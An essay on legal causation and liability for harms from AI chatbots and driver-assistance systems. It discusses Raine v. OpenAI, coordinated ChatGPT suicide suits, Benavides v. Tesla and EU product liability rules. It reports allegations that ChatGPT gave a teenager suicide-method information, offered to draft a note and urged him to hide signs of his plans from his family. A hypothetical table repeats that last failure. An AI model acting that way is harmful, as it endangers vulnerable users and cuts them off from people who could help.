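The range can narrow if there is also evidence about people who chose for themselves. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over Mr A, who chose to take a painkiller and died. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients assigned the drug died, compared with 14 in 1,000 of those not assigned it. The excess share is only 12.5%, so the manufacturer appears to have a strong defence. But among patients who made their own choice, 2 in 1,000 users died, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users.

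Among 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users from this second group, 28 people would die if nobody took the drug, according to the trial. The 28 non-users who died account for all of these deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug. The drug therefore killed both users who died, presumably including Mr A, and the probability of causation is 100%, not 12.5%.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and the result is extremely sensitive to them. If one more person in 1,000 had died in the trial without the drug, the probability given by the formula could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The example is more useful as a warning against relying on a trial alone than as a method that a court could use with real data.

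Facts about the claimant are a more practical source of help. Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of `Probabilities of Causation'*, divides people by their known characteristics and calculates the bounds within each group, which can narrow the range without any further assumptions. Suppose that the rates of 3 and 2 per 10,000 come from two million users, half of them exposed to the faulty behaviour:

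| Users | Harmed among the exposed | Harmed among the others | Range for the probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 in each half with an earlier crisis | 190 | 180 | 5% to 100% |
| 900,000 in each half without one | 110 | 20 | 82% to 100% |
| All | 300 | 200 | 33% to 100% |

A harmed user with no earlier crisis could now prove causation without assuming anything about prevention. If the user had been in crisis before, the statistics are little help in deciding whether the output caused the harm. Both sides in a lawsuit therefore care about the claimant's history, though each can also be expected to argue for the grouping that helps its case.

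A person's exposure to a chatbot can also range from one bad reply to hundreds. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends the bounds to causes and effects with more than two possible values. If the necessary data existed, a court could use this extension to ask whether fewer bad replies would have led to less serious harm.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), filed in San Francisco that August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They make seven claims: defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence; breach of California's unfair competition law; wrongful death; and a survival action, which pursues the claims Adam would have had.

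The Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant over thousands of chats, drew him away from his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to write the first draft of a suicide note. They say his death was the predictable result of design choices, including a memory that stored personal details and a tendency to affirm whatever he expressed. This is partly a claim of general causation, because it implies that the same design would endanger other users.

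One allegation bears directly on specific causation. According to the complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where somebody would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. If the transcript confirms this, a different reply at that moment might have led someone to step in. Toxicologists rarely have such evidence, because a chemical leaves no record of what the patient was about to do when it took effect. The Raines would still have to persuade a jury that Adam would have left the sign and that his family would have found it in time.

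OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, the company said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted "selective portions" of his chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

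Like the earlier crises in the table, Adam's history raises the chance that he would have died anyway, and so lowers the minimum probability that ChatGPT was the cause. It doesn't lower the maximum, because somebody who has had suicidal thoughts for years without acting on them may be especially vulnerable to a bad conversation.

### What 100 referrals to help can show

A count of good replies is a population-level statistic about a single user's conversations. It can refute the claim that ChatGPT never told Adam to get help, but it can't show that the other replies were harmless. The two sides' accounts may both be true. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave detailed information about suicide while "sometimes adding perfunctory crisis resources". A reply that did both could be included in OpenAI's count of 100 and also be one of the replies the family is suing over.

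The number of referrals also has to be compared with the number of messages that may have called for one. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. If each referral responded to a different flagged message, 100 referrals would cover about a quarter of them. That could be a poor record or a reasonable one, depending on what the other flagged messages contained.

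OpenAI's best argument from the count is that if Adam didn't act on 100 suggestions to seek help, one more in place of a harmful reply might well have changed nothing. This is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT should have mentioned a helpline more often, but a much weaker one to the claims that ChatGPT encouraged him or should have ended the conversations. A court has to compare what happened with some alternative, and the probability of causation depends on whether that alternative is one more referral, no harmful replies, or no conversation at all. The right alternative depends on what the developer was obliged to do, which is a question about negligence and defect.

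Proof that Adam would otherwise have lived might not be enough. Courts have traditionally, with exceptions, treated a person's decision to end their life as breaking the chain of responsibility. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that someone whose negligence causes a mental illness may be liable for a resulting suicide if the illness produced an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the person who died could still control the act. The court applied a less demanding test to defendants who intend to cause serious mental distress. Under the negligence rule, a jury may have to decide how much control a person had in the last hours of their life. Psychiatrists will disagree about that, and Faigman and colleagues would ask whether any of them has a tested method for determining it.

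### The other suits

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to handle some of these claims together. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined 12 California suits for joint management and paused them until they had a trial judge. The petition had covered eight cases. Five of those concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination, and Matthew Raine opposed it.

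The claimants' lawyers argued that the cases involve the same version of the same product, and that this mattered more than the differences between the people. That is plausible for general causation, which a court could examine once for everybody, but specific causation will still have to be examined separately for each person. The suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, shows why. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), state that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If a court accepts this, OpenAI can't point to earlier suicidal thoughts, as it does in Adam Raine's case.

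Ruling out other causes is a common way to argue for specific causation, but its strength depends on how often the harm happens without any known cause. In the table, the minimum is 82% instead of 100% because 20 harms occurred among unexposed users with no earlier crisis. If suicides without visible warning signs are fairly common among teenagers, the absence of another explanation is weaker evidence that the chatbot caused a particular suicide.

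Courts have said little about causation so far. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a law-firm commentary from around the start of 2026, notes that the court in *Raine* had not resolved it. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an earlier case against a different chatbot company, settled before the court reached the merits. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but the ruling concerned overlap with the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

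Lawyers told a judge in July that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, writes that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December the number had grown to 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

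State governments may be able to avoid proving what caused a particular person's death, which is the hardest part of the problem. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. A suit over misleading claims generally doesn't require proof that they caused any particular death, so a state can rely much more heavily on population-level evidence, although a win wouldn't establish what happened to Adam Raine or Mathias Habib.

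### How many users are in crisis

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, and that the estimates might change considerably.

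The figures show that a very large number of people talk to ChatGPT while in serious distress, but without a comparison group they can't show that ChatGPT caused any of it. In a typical year, about one American adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide, so a product with hundreds of millions of users would have many users in crisis even if it had no effect on them. The world suicide rate is about nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, around 70,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A list of users who died therefore can't establish general causation, however long it is.

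But OpenAI can't use the same figures to prove that ChatGPT is harmless. If it had caused a few hundred additional deaths, they would be impossible to detect among 70,000 deaths. The estimates also don't show what ChatGPT told the 1.2 million people, or what happened to them afterwards.

OpenAI also reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the tests because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations is probably lower than 9%. Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million, which gives 108,000 people a week, would therefore probably overestimate how many get a bad reply.

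A better test of general causation would randomise who gets a model update first. If OpenAI gave a safer model to a random half of its users a month before the rest, it could compare how often people in each half later showed signs of crisis. A lower rate among those with the safer model would be good evidence that the older model's behaviour made some people worse. Deaths would be much harder to study this way, because OpenAI usually doesn't find out when a user has died.

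## Whether the law judges the act or the design

To decide whether a faulty answer made a difference, a court has to know what the developer should have done instead, and that depends on the legal claim. In an American court, the woman who bled after taking ibuprofen with warfarin could accuse the developer of negligence or argue that the chatbot is a defective product. For some versions of these claims, the court would mostly examine the one answer she received, while for others it would examine the design behind all 100 million answers, and the developer's failure rate would matter much more.

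### Negligence

If a pharmacist had told the woman that ibuprofen was fine, a jury in a negligence case would judge his care by that one answer, and twenty years of good advice would be no defence. A chatbot can't be careless, so a court has to look for carelessness in the people who built or deployed it, who made most of their choices months earlier and for every user at once.

Judge Learned Hand gave a famous formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if

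B < P · L,

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose the medical chatbot gives its 100 million answers in a year, and a drug-interaction check costing $2 million would prevent 40 of the 55 dangerous answers about combining medicines. If each dangerous answer does $100,000 of harm on average, the check prevents $4 million of harm, and the developer is negligent if it leaves the check out. A developer with a tenth as many users would prevent only $400,000 of harm for the same $2 million, so leaving the check out would be reasonable. Two women could therefore get the same bad answer from equally unreliable chatbots, and only the one who used the more popular chatbot would have a good claim.

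Juries rarely see a calculation like this, because judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. The Canadian tribunal that ruled against Air Canada didn't weigh the cost of a better chatbot either. But when a large developer defends its testing in court, the argument will probably be about costs and benefits across all users.

### Manufacturing defects and design defects

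A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design. Suppose one lemonade bottle in ten million leaves the factory with a crack and explodes in a customer's hand. Liability is strict, so the manufacturer has to pay even if its quality control was excellent. The court compares only that bottle with its intended design, so the 9,999,999 sound bottles are no defence.

Although a dangerous answer looks a lot like the cracked bottle, it usually comes from a model that matches its design. Every user of the chatbot gets the same model, and its random choice of words will sometimes produce a bad answer. The woman could claim a manufacturing defect only in unusual circumstances, such as when one server has a corrupted copy of the model.

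She could reply that the plan is what the developer meant the chatbot to do. Some developers publish detailed rules for their models' behaviour, and if those rules are the intended design, every answer that breaks them is a manufacturing defect. Her case would then be easy to prove, but developers would also face more liability for publishing strict rules than vague ones. A court is more likely to treat the rules as a goal that training only approximates.

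A *design defect* is a fault in the plan itself, which every copy shares. Under the *risk-utility test*, the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and show that the product is not reasonably safe without it. The court considers everyone the change would affect. Suppose the woman's lawyers propose two alternatives to the chatbot's current design:

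| Design | People harmed by bad answers | People harmed because they got no answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current design | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Refuse all questions about combining medicines | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Check answers against a drug-interaction database | 25 | 1 | 26 |

Either alternative would have protected her. But refusing all such questions would harm more people overall, so she would lose if that were the only alternative she could offer. She would have a strong case if she proposed the database, unless it were very expensive. A low failure rate wouldn't defeat that claim, because even a chatbot that made fewer mistakes than any pharmacist could have a defective design if a cheap change would halve the number of people it harmed.

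Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. This test is much closer to a judgement about one output. Someone who tells a medical chatbot that she takes warfarin probably expects it not to recommend ibuprofen. But most people know that chatbots make mistakes, and developers print reminders of this below the conversation. If those reminders lower consumers' expectations, a reputation for errors could partly protect a developer from liability. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court limited the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be, which may rule out many disputes about AI.

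American courts have also been reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability didn't extend to the ideas in the book. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the chatbot case that later settled, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app rather than its ideas or expressions. This distinction encourages claimants to challenge the design that produced a harmful sentence rather than the sentence itself.

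When a model is working as built, then, a bad output is usually evidence of a design defect rather than a defect itself. The woman has to use her transcript to show a flaw in the design, such as that the chatbot forgets the start of long conversations. If the answer was a rare failure that no known change would have prevented, she may lose even though it was plainly wrong.

Some scholars would let her win anyway. Gabriel Weil has argued for treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. A company engaged in such an activity pays for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, however careful the company was. Under this rule, a low failure rate would reduce the total damages a developer pays but would not be a defense against any particular claim. The rule is harder to justify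 for a medical chatbot than for explosives, because most people the chatbot advises would otherwise get advice elsewhere, and that advice would sometimes be wrong too.

### Inferring a breach from a malfunction

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes a more modest change. He would allow, but not require, juries to infer from certain model malfunctions that the developer probably breached its duty. The claimant would not need to identify the exact mistake in the developer's training or testing.

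The proposal extends *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a court infer negligence from certain kinds of accident, such as a sponge left inside a patient. Product liability has a similar *malfunction doctrine*. If a new car's steering fails on an ordinary drive, the owner can often win without identifying the faulty part, as long as such failures normally result from a defect and other causes, such as bad maintenance, don't explain this one.

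How good the inference is depends on how much more often careless developers' models malfunction in that way. Suppose careful developers handle 95% of all use and careless ones handle 5%. Consider two kinds of failure:

| Failure | Rate for careful developers | Rate for careless developers | Chance that a careless developer was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urging a user in crisis to hide their plans from family | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 84% |
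| Giving the wrong date for a historical event | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 10% |

A jury could reasonably infer carelessness from the first failure but not from the second. Ramakrishnan's proposal therefore depends heavily on the word "certain", and somebody has to decide which malfunctions it covers.

A developer doesn't defeat the inference by pointing out that a product with a billion users will produce some terrible outputs however careful the developer is. More use increases the number of bad outputs from careful and careless developers alike, and the 84% depends only on their relative shares. A better objection is that nobody has measured these rates, so the jury would be guessing. Courts tolerate the same ignorance in cases about sponges left in patients, partly because the hospital can explain what happened much better than the patient can. A developer with complete logs is in a similar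 position, and the inference would give it a good reason to produce them.

### Geistfeld's case for judging the fleet

The debate over automated driving is older and more detailed than the one over chatbots. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld, a tort law professor at New York University, made the leading argument for judging the whole fleet.

Geistfeld starts from the fact that the same operating system drives every automated car of a given model, whereas human drivers each have their own habits and lapses. If a car crashes while the system is working as the manufacturer intended, the crash results from the design. He argues that a court should therefore judge the design, and that aggregate performance is the right evidence for doing so. If testing shows that the vehicle is sufficiently safer than human drivers, the manufacturer has met its duty to design a reasonably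 safe driver. It must also warn consumers of the remaining risk, and Geistfeld suggests that the cost of insuring the car could convey that risk.

The manufacturer would still be liable for malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. But it would avoid a finding that the car drove badly in one crash if the car was functioning properly and the fleet was safe enough. Geistfeld worries that uncertainty about liability could delay a technology that would save many lives. A jury that considers only one crash sees the person the car hit but not the people human drivers would have hurt.

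One objection is that a fleet could hurt far fewer people overall than human drivers do but hit more wheelchair users. Geistfeld partly anticipates this by requiring manufacturers to give bystanders' safety the same weight as their customers', but a comparison of total crashes wouldn't reveal the problem. A second objection is that once a manufacturer has passed the threshold, it would have less reason to fix a known flaw that causes a few crashes a year. A defender of the fleet approach could keep the ordinary risk-utility claim for cases where the manufacturer ignored a cheap fix. That seems sensible, but it would bring back much of the uncertainty Geistfeld wants to remove.

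### Widen and Koopman's computer driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and the engineer Philip Koopman want the law to judge the driving in each crash. They propose that it recognise a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver. If the computer driver runs a red light and hits someone, the injured person could bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the manufacturer would pay.

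Widen and Koopman start from the premise that a driver owes each person on the road a duty to drive carefully. Someone who runs a red light can't defend himself by pointing to thirty years without an accident, and they see no reason to give a computer this defence. They also argue that a product liability case makes no sense for a broken wrist, because it needs expensive engineering experts and a fight over access to the software. Negligence cases about driving are routine, and a jury that knows the traffic rules can decide them from a video.

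Negligence does not depend on what the defendant was thinking, so a computer could be negligent even though it has no state of mind. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a haystack that caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgement, but the court held him to the standard of an ordinary prudent person. A court could compare a computer's driving with that standard just as easily.

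A harder complaint to answer is that this approach penalises computers for their odd mistakes and gives them no credit for the crashes they avoid. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, 900 of them caused by a careless driver. Automated cars have 180 over the same distance. In 60 of these, the car does something that would be careless in a human. The other 120 are nobody's fault, and no car malfunctions in any of the 180.

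| | Injury crashes | Crashes with a claim for careless or defective driving |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1,000 | 900 |
| Automated cars, judged as a fleet | 180 | 0 |
| Automated cars, judged crash by crash | 180 | 60 |

If a court judged the fleet as a whole, the people in those 60 crashes would lose a claim they would have had against a human driver. If it judged each crash, the manufacturer would pay in 60 cases, compared with 900 for the human drivers it replaced. A company whose cars are much safer should be able to afford that, and insurance could spread the cost among its passengers. This is a strong argument against the fear that liability will keep safe cars off the road, though it is weaker if juries award far more against a large company than against an ordinary driver.

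The human standard can also be too lenient. A car with cameras on every side might hit a child whom no human driver would have seen, even though a better-designed car would have stopped in time. The computer driver wouldn't be negligent under the human standard, so the child's family would still need a product liability claim. The two approaches can therefore coexist, with negligence as a minimum standard for each act and product liability as a standard for the design.

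I think judging each act is the fairer way to compensate people for bad driving, and that the fleet's record is the better evidence of whether the design is acceptable. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is a strong argument against banning its cars, but it doesn't justify making a pedestrian pay her own hospital bill when one of them runs a red light and hits her.

A similar rule might work for the medical chatbot, because pharmacists have well-established duties that a court could apply to its answer. The rule would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that had been someone's closest confidant for months, because few people have ever done that job for strangers and the law has no settled standard for doing it well.

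### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to consider many of these questions in *Benavides v. Tesla*, although the car in that case had a human driver. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes the crash in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver remains responsible. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

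The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It gave no audible warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Bloom ended their manufacturing-defect claim before trial but let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. In its August motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) lists three alleged design defects: Autopilot worked on a road outside the conditions Tesla had designed it for, it checked only whether the driver's hands were on the wheel and not whether he was watching the road, and the emergency braking responded only to vehicles ahead in the same lane.

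The evidence about driver monitoring connected the design to McGee in particular. If a driver ignored repeated warnings, Autopilot switched itself off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, put the car in park, and drove on with Autopilot working again. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

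Alan Moore, an engineer testifying for the claimants, argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. He reasoned that McGee either would have had no Autopilot that day and paid more attention, or would already have become more careful because of the threat of losing it. Tesla replied that a suspension policy would have changed the timing of all McGee's earlier strikeouts, so nobody could know whether he would have been suspended on that date. Bloom called Tesla's argument persuasive but held that an expert didn't need to be certain, and let the jury hear Moore's opinion. She noted that Tesla had since introduced a suspension policy.

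According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by a law firm that defends companies, Bloom found that the claimants had raised issues for a jury under both of Florida's design tests. A jury could find that ordinary consumers would not expect a system to switch on in conditions it wasn't designed for, and that stricter limits on where it worked were a feasible alternative.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's third is roughly $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

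### The many drivers whom a feature helps

Tesla's main argument to the court is that any safety feature "may embolden a few reckless drivers while enhancing safety for countless ...". Tesla says that if manufacturers have to pay whenever a reckless driver misuses such a feature, they will stop offering new ones and more people will die. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that under Florida law a manufacturer "is not an insurer for all physical injuries caused by its product".

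The argument has some force. Seat belts probably make a few people drive faster, and it would be absurd to hold their manufacturers liable for that. But in a risk-utility case, the court has to compare Autopilot with a slightly different Autopilot, not with a car that has no Autopilot. Suppose the system as sold prevents 100 deaths and causes 10, while a version with a one-week suspension would prevent 99 and cause 4. On balance, the system as sold saves 90 lives and the alternative saves 95. The 90 lives show that Tesla was right to offer some version of Autopilot, but not that it was right to offer this one.

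Tesla also argued that each proposed change would have made things worse. Braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars stop for imaginary hazards, and other cars might have hit them. Restricting Autopilot to certain roads would have taken a safety feature away from careful drivers elsewhere. Tesla pointed out that more than 70 models on sale in 2019 had driver-assistance systems, and only one, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, restricted where the system worked. This evidence was relevant because Florida juries must consider the state of the art when the product was made. These arguments are better than Tesla's argument about countless other drivers because they address the alternatives, though they do less to explain why McGee could restart Autopilot within minutes of his 23rd strikeout.

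Tesla's remaining argument is that McGee alone caused the crash. He admitted that he would have stopped if he had been watching the road, and the claimants' experts conceded that he might have been looking for his phone even in a car without Autopilot. The jury evidently accepted that more than one cause could contribute to a crash, and assigned McGee most of the responsibility.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July asking the court to reverse the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. The cap would reduce the punitive damages from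 $200 million to about $128 million. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending.

### When other accidents count as evidence

The claimants wanted to tell the jury about 232 other crashes involving Teslas. The rule American courts apply to such evidence is their closest thing to a method for reasoning from many events to one. The party offering another accident as evidence must show that it is *substantially similar* to the one in dispute. The Eleventh Circuit also requires that the other accident not be too distant in time, and that its value as evidence outweigh the risk of prejudicing or confusing the jury.

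Before ruling, Bloom ordered the claimants to provide eight kinds of information about each crash, which she repeats in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025). Most of them have a natural equivalent for a chatbot:

| What Bloom required about each crash | Possible equivalent for a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| Year and model of the car | Name and version of the model |
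| Date | Date of the conversation |
| Differences from McGee's version of Autopilot | Differences in the instructions, filters and tools around the model |
| Whether Autopilot was on | Whether the model wrote the answer |
| Type of collision | Type of question and type of error |
| Alleged defect | Alleged defect, such as forgetting the start of long conversations |
| A source that isn't hearsay | A transcript or log |
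| Any other relevant facts | Any other relevant facts, such as the user's earlier messages |

The claimants described three crashes. In the first, in 2016, the driver of a Model S relied too heavily on Autopilot. In the second, in Japan, a Model X accelerated when the vehicle in front moved aside, and failed to detect a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle and pedestrians. In the third, a Model 3 drove under a lorry at 68 miles per hour, about ten seconds after its driver switched on Autopilot.

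Tesla objected that none of these drivers was pressing the accelerator, had his hands on the wheel, or was reaching for something he had dropped. Bloom admitted evidence of all three crashes and left it to the jury to decide how much the differences mattered. In her view, the crashes were enough to show that Tesla had notice of the problem before McGee's crash, because all the drivers had been distracted despite Tesla's monitoring system. How similar a court requires crashes to be depends on what the evidence is for. An earlier crash can put a company on notice that drivers stop paying attention without proving that the same failure occurred in a later one.

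She excluded the other 229. Of these, 211 came from a federal regulator's report on crashes in which a Tesla using Autopilot had hit something in its path, and Tesla had described the other 18 in written answers. The claimants hadn't said which models crashed, what they hit, how Tesla had changed Autopilot in the meantime, or whether the crashes happened before or after McGee's. Without this information, Bloom couldn't tell whether any differences mattered.

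The judge admitted three crashes and excluded 229, but even all 232 wouldn't have given the jury a failure rate, because nobody had told it how many miles Teslas had driven on Autopilot or how often similar cars crashed without it. Three well-documented crashes were enough to show that Tesla knew about the problem. The rule is therefore a practical answer to the reference class problem. A judge only has to find crashes similar enough to support the particular inference the jury is supposed to draw, rather than the one correct group of crashes.

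The rule disadvantages people with little access to data. A claimant who knows of 200 complaints about a chatbot may be unable to describe any of them in enough detail to satisfy it, because the developer holds the transcripts. Tesla still maintains that the three crashes were too different from McGee's and cites their admission into evidence as a reason for a new trial.

Manufacturers can face a similar hurdle when they offer a good safety record as evidence. In *Jones v. Pak-Mor Manufacturing* (1985), Arizona's highest court allowed a manufacturer to offer evidence that nobody had reported earlier accidents with its product, but only if it could show that people had used the product in similar conditions and that it would probably have heard about any accidents. A chatbot developer would find it difficult to show that it would have heard. Someone who follows bad advice about ibuprofen and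 suffers bleeding may never realise that the advice caused it, let alone report it.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has taken a different approach to claimants who can't examine how a product works. Its new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to an AI system. The directive expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without fault for defects that cause death, injury or certain other harm to individuals, including medically recognised psychological harm.

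A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but people may be entitled to expect more safety than they actually do. A reminder that chatbots make mistakes therefore might not help a developer much. The court must consider all the circumstances, including how the product's ability to learn after its release affects its safety.

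The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes each step easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The woman who took ibuprofen could ask for the developer's tests on drug interactions and its records of similar complaints.

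The court must presume that the product is defective if any of three things is true:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

The last of these is close to Ramakrishnan's proposal, except that the European court must presume a defect, while his jury could infer a breach but would not have to. A car that accelerates into a wall has obviously malfunctioned, but it is less clear that a fluent, confident answer about ibuprofen is an obvious malfunction, since only someone who knows about drug interactions would notice anything wrong.

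Once she has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused her harm if that kind of harm is typically consistent with the defect. Serious bleeding is typical of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, so this could spare her much of the argument about whether she would have bled anyway. If her case remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, she would have to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and a developer would presumably try to do so with its failure rate. That could be good evidence against a claim that the chatbot is generally unreliable, but weak evidence against a claim about long conversations involving warfarin.

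Under European law, too, a population-level risk can make an individual product defective. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a manufacturer had found that a component in some of its pacemakers might wear out early, and surgeons replaced several of the devices without proof that those ones were faulty. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could treat every device in the group as defective because of the abnormal risk, given how much safety a patient is entitled to expect from a pacemaker. Every copy of an AI model shares the same tendencies, so a claimant might use this reasoning against a system with an unusually high failure rate, though she would still have to connect the defect to her own injury.

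A chatbot developer's best defence may be that its answers are information, not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the Court of Justice held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information and the content of digital files. But a chatbot uses software, which is now a product, to generate advice for one person in response to what she typed. The woman would therefore do better to complain about the software's tendency to ignore a patient's medication than about the sentence that recommended ibuprofen.

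## When good results overall do not answer one person's complaint

AI systems also make or shape decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan, a benefit or a prison sentence. A pharmacist can usually spot bad advice about ibuprofen by reading it, but a wrong refusal is harder to spot because it often depends on a prediction that nobody will ever test.

Suppose a bank's AI system considers loan applications from 90,000 people who would repay and 10,000 who wouldn't. It approves 87,000 of those who would repay and refuses 7,000 of those who wouldn't, so it is right about 94% of applicants. But 3,000 of the 10,000 people it refuses would have repaid. For a woman it has refused, the relevant error rate is therefore 30%, not the overall 6%. She can't show that she is one of the 3,000, because she never got a loan to repay.

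Her complaint may be about the information the bank used rather than its prediction. The bank may have had someone else's debts on her file, or it may have counted something against her that it had no right to consider, such as her sex. A high accuracy rate is a poor answer to either complaint. American courts were deciding when group statistics could justify how one person was treated long before anyone used AI for such decisions.

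### A true generalisation about women

The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) concerned an employer whose statistics were correct. The Department had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees, and paid equal monthly pensions to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more on average. The Department therefore made each woman contribute 14.84% more than a comparable man, which reduced her take-home pay.

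The Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids an employer to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. Both sides agreed that women as a class outlive men. But many women die younger than the average man, and those women would have taken home less pay during their careers and received nothing extra in retirement. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that even a true generalisation about a class can't justify disqualifying a person it doesn't apply to.

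The Department replied that nobody could know in advance which women would die early, so men would subsidise women if everyone paid the same. Stevens answered that group insurance always involves subsidies. Healthy workers pay for the medical care of the less healthy, and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. He thought only habit made one subsidy seem less fair than another.

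Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting on this point, thought pensions were a special case. A strong woman can disprove a generalisation about women's strength by doing heavy work, but nobody can prove at 30 that she will die at 70. Burger argued that when such proof is impossible, using reliable statistics is the closest an employer can get to treating people as individuals.

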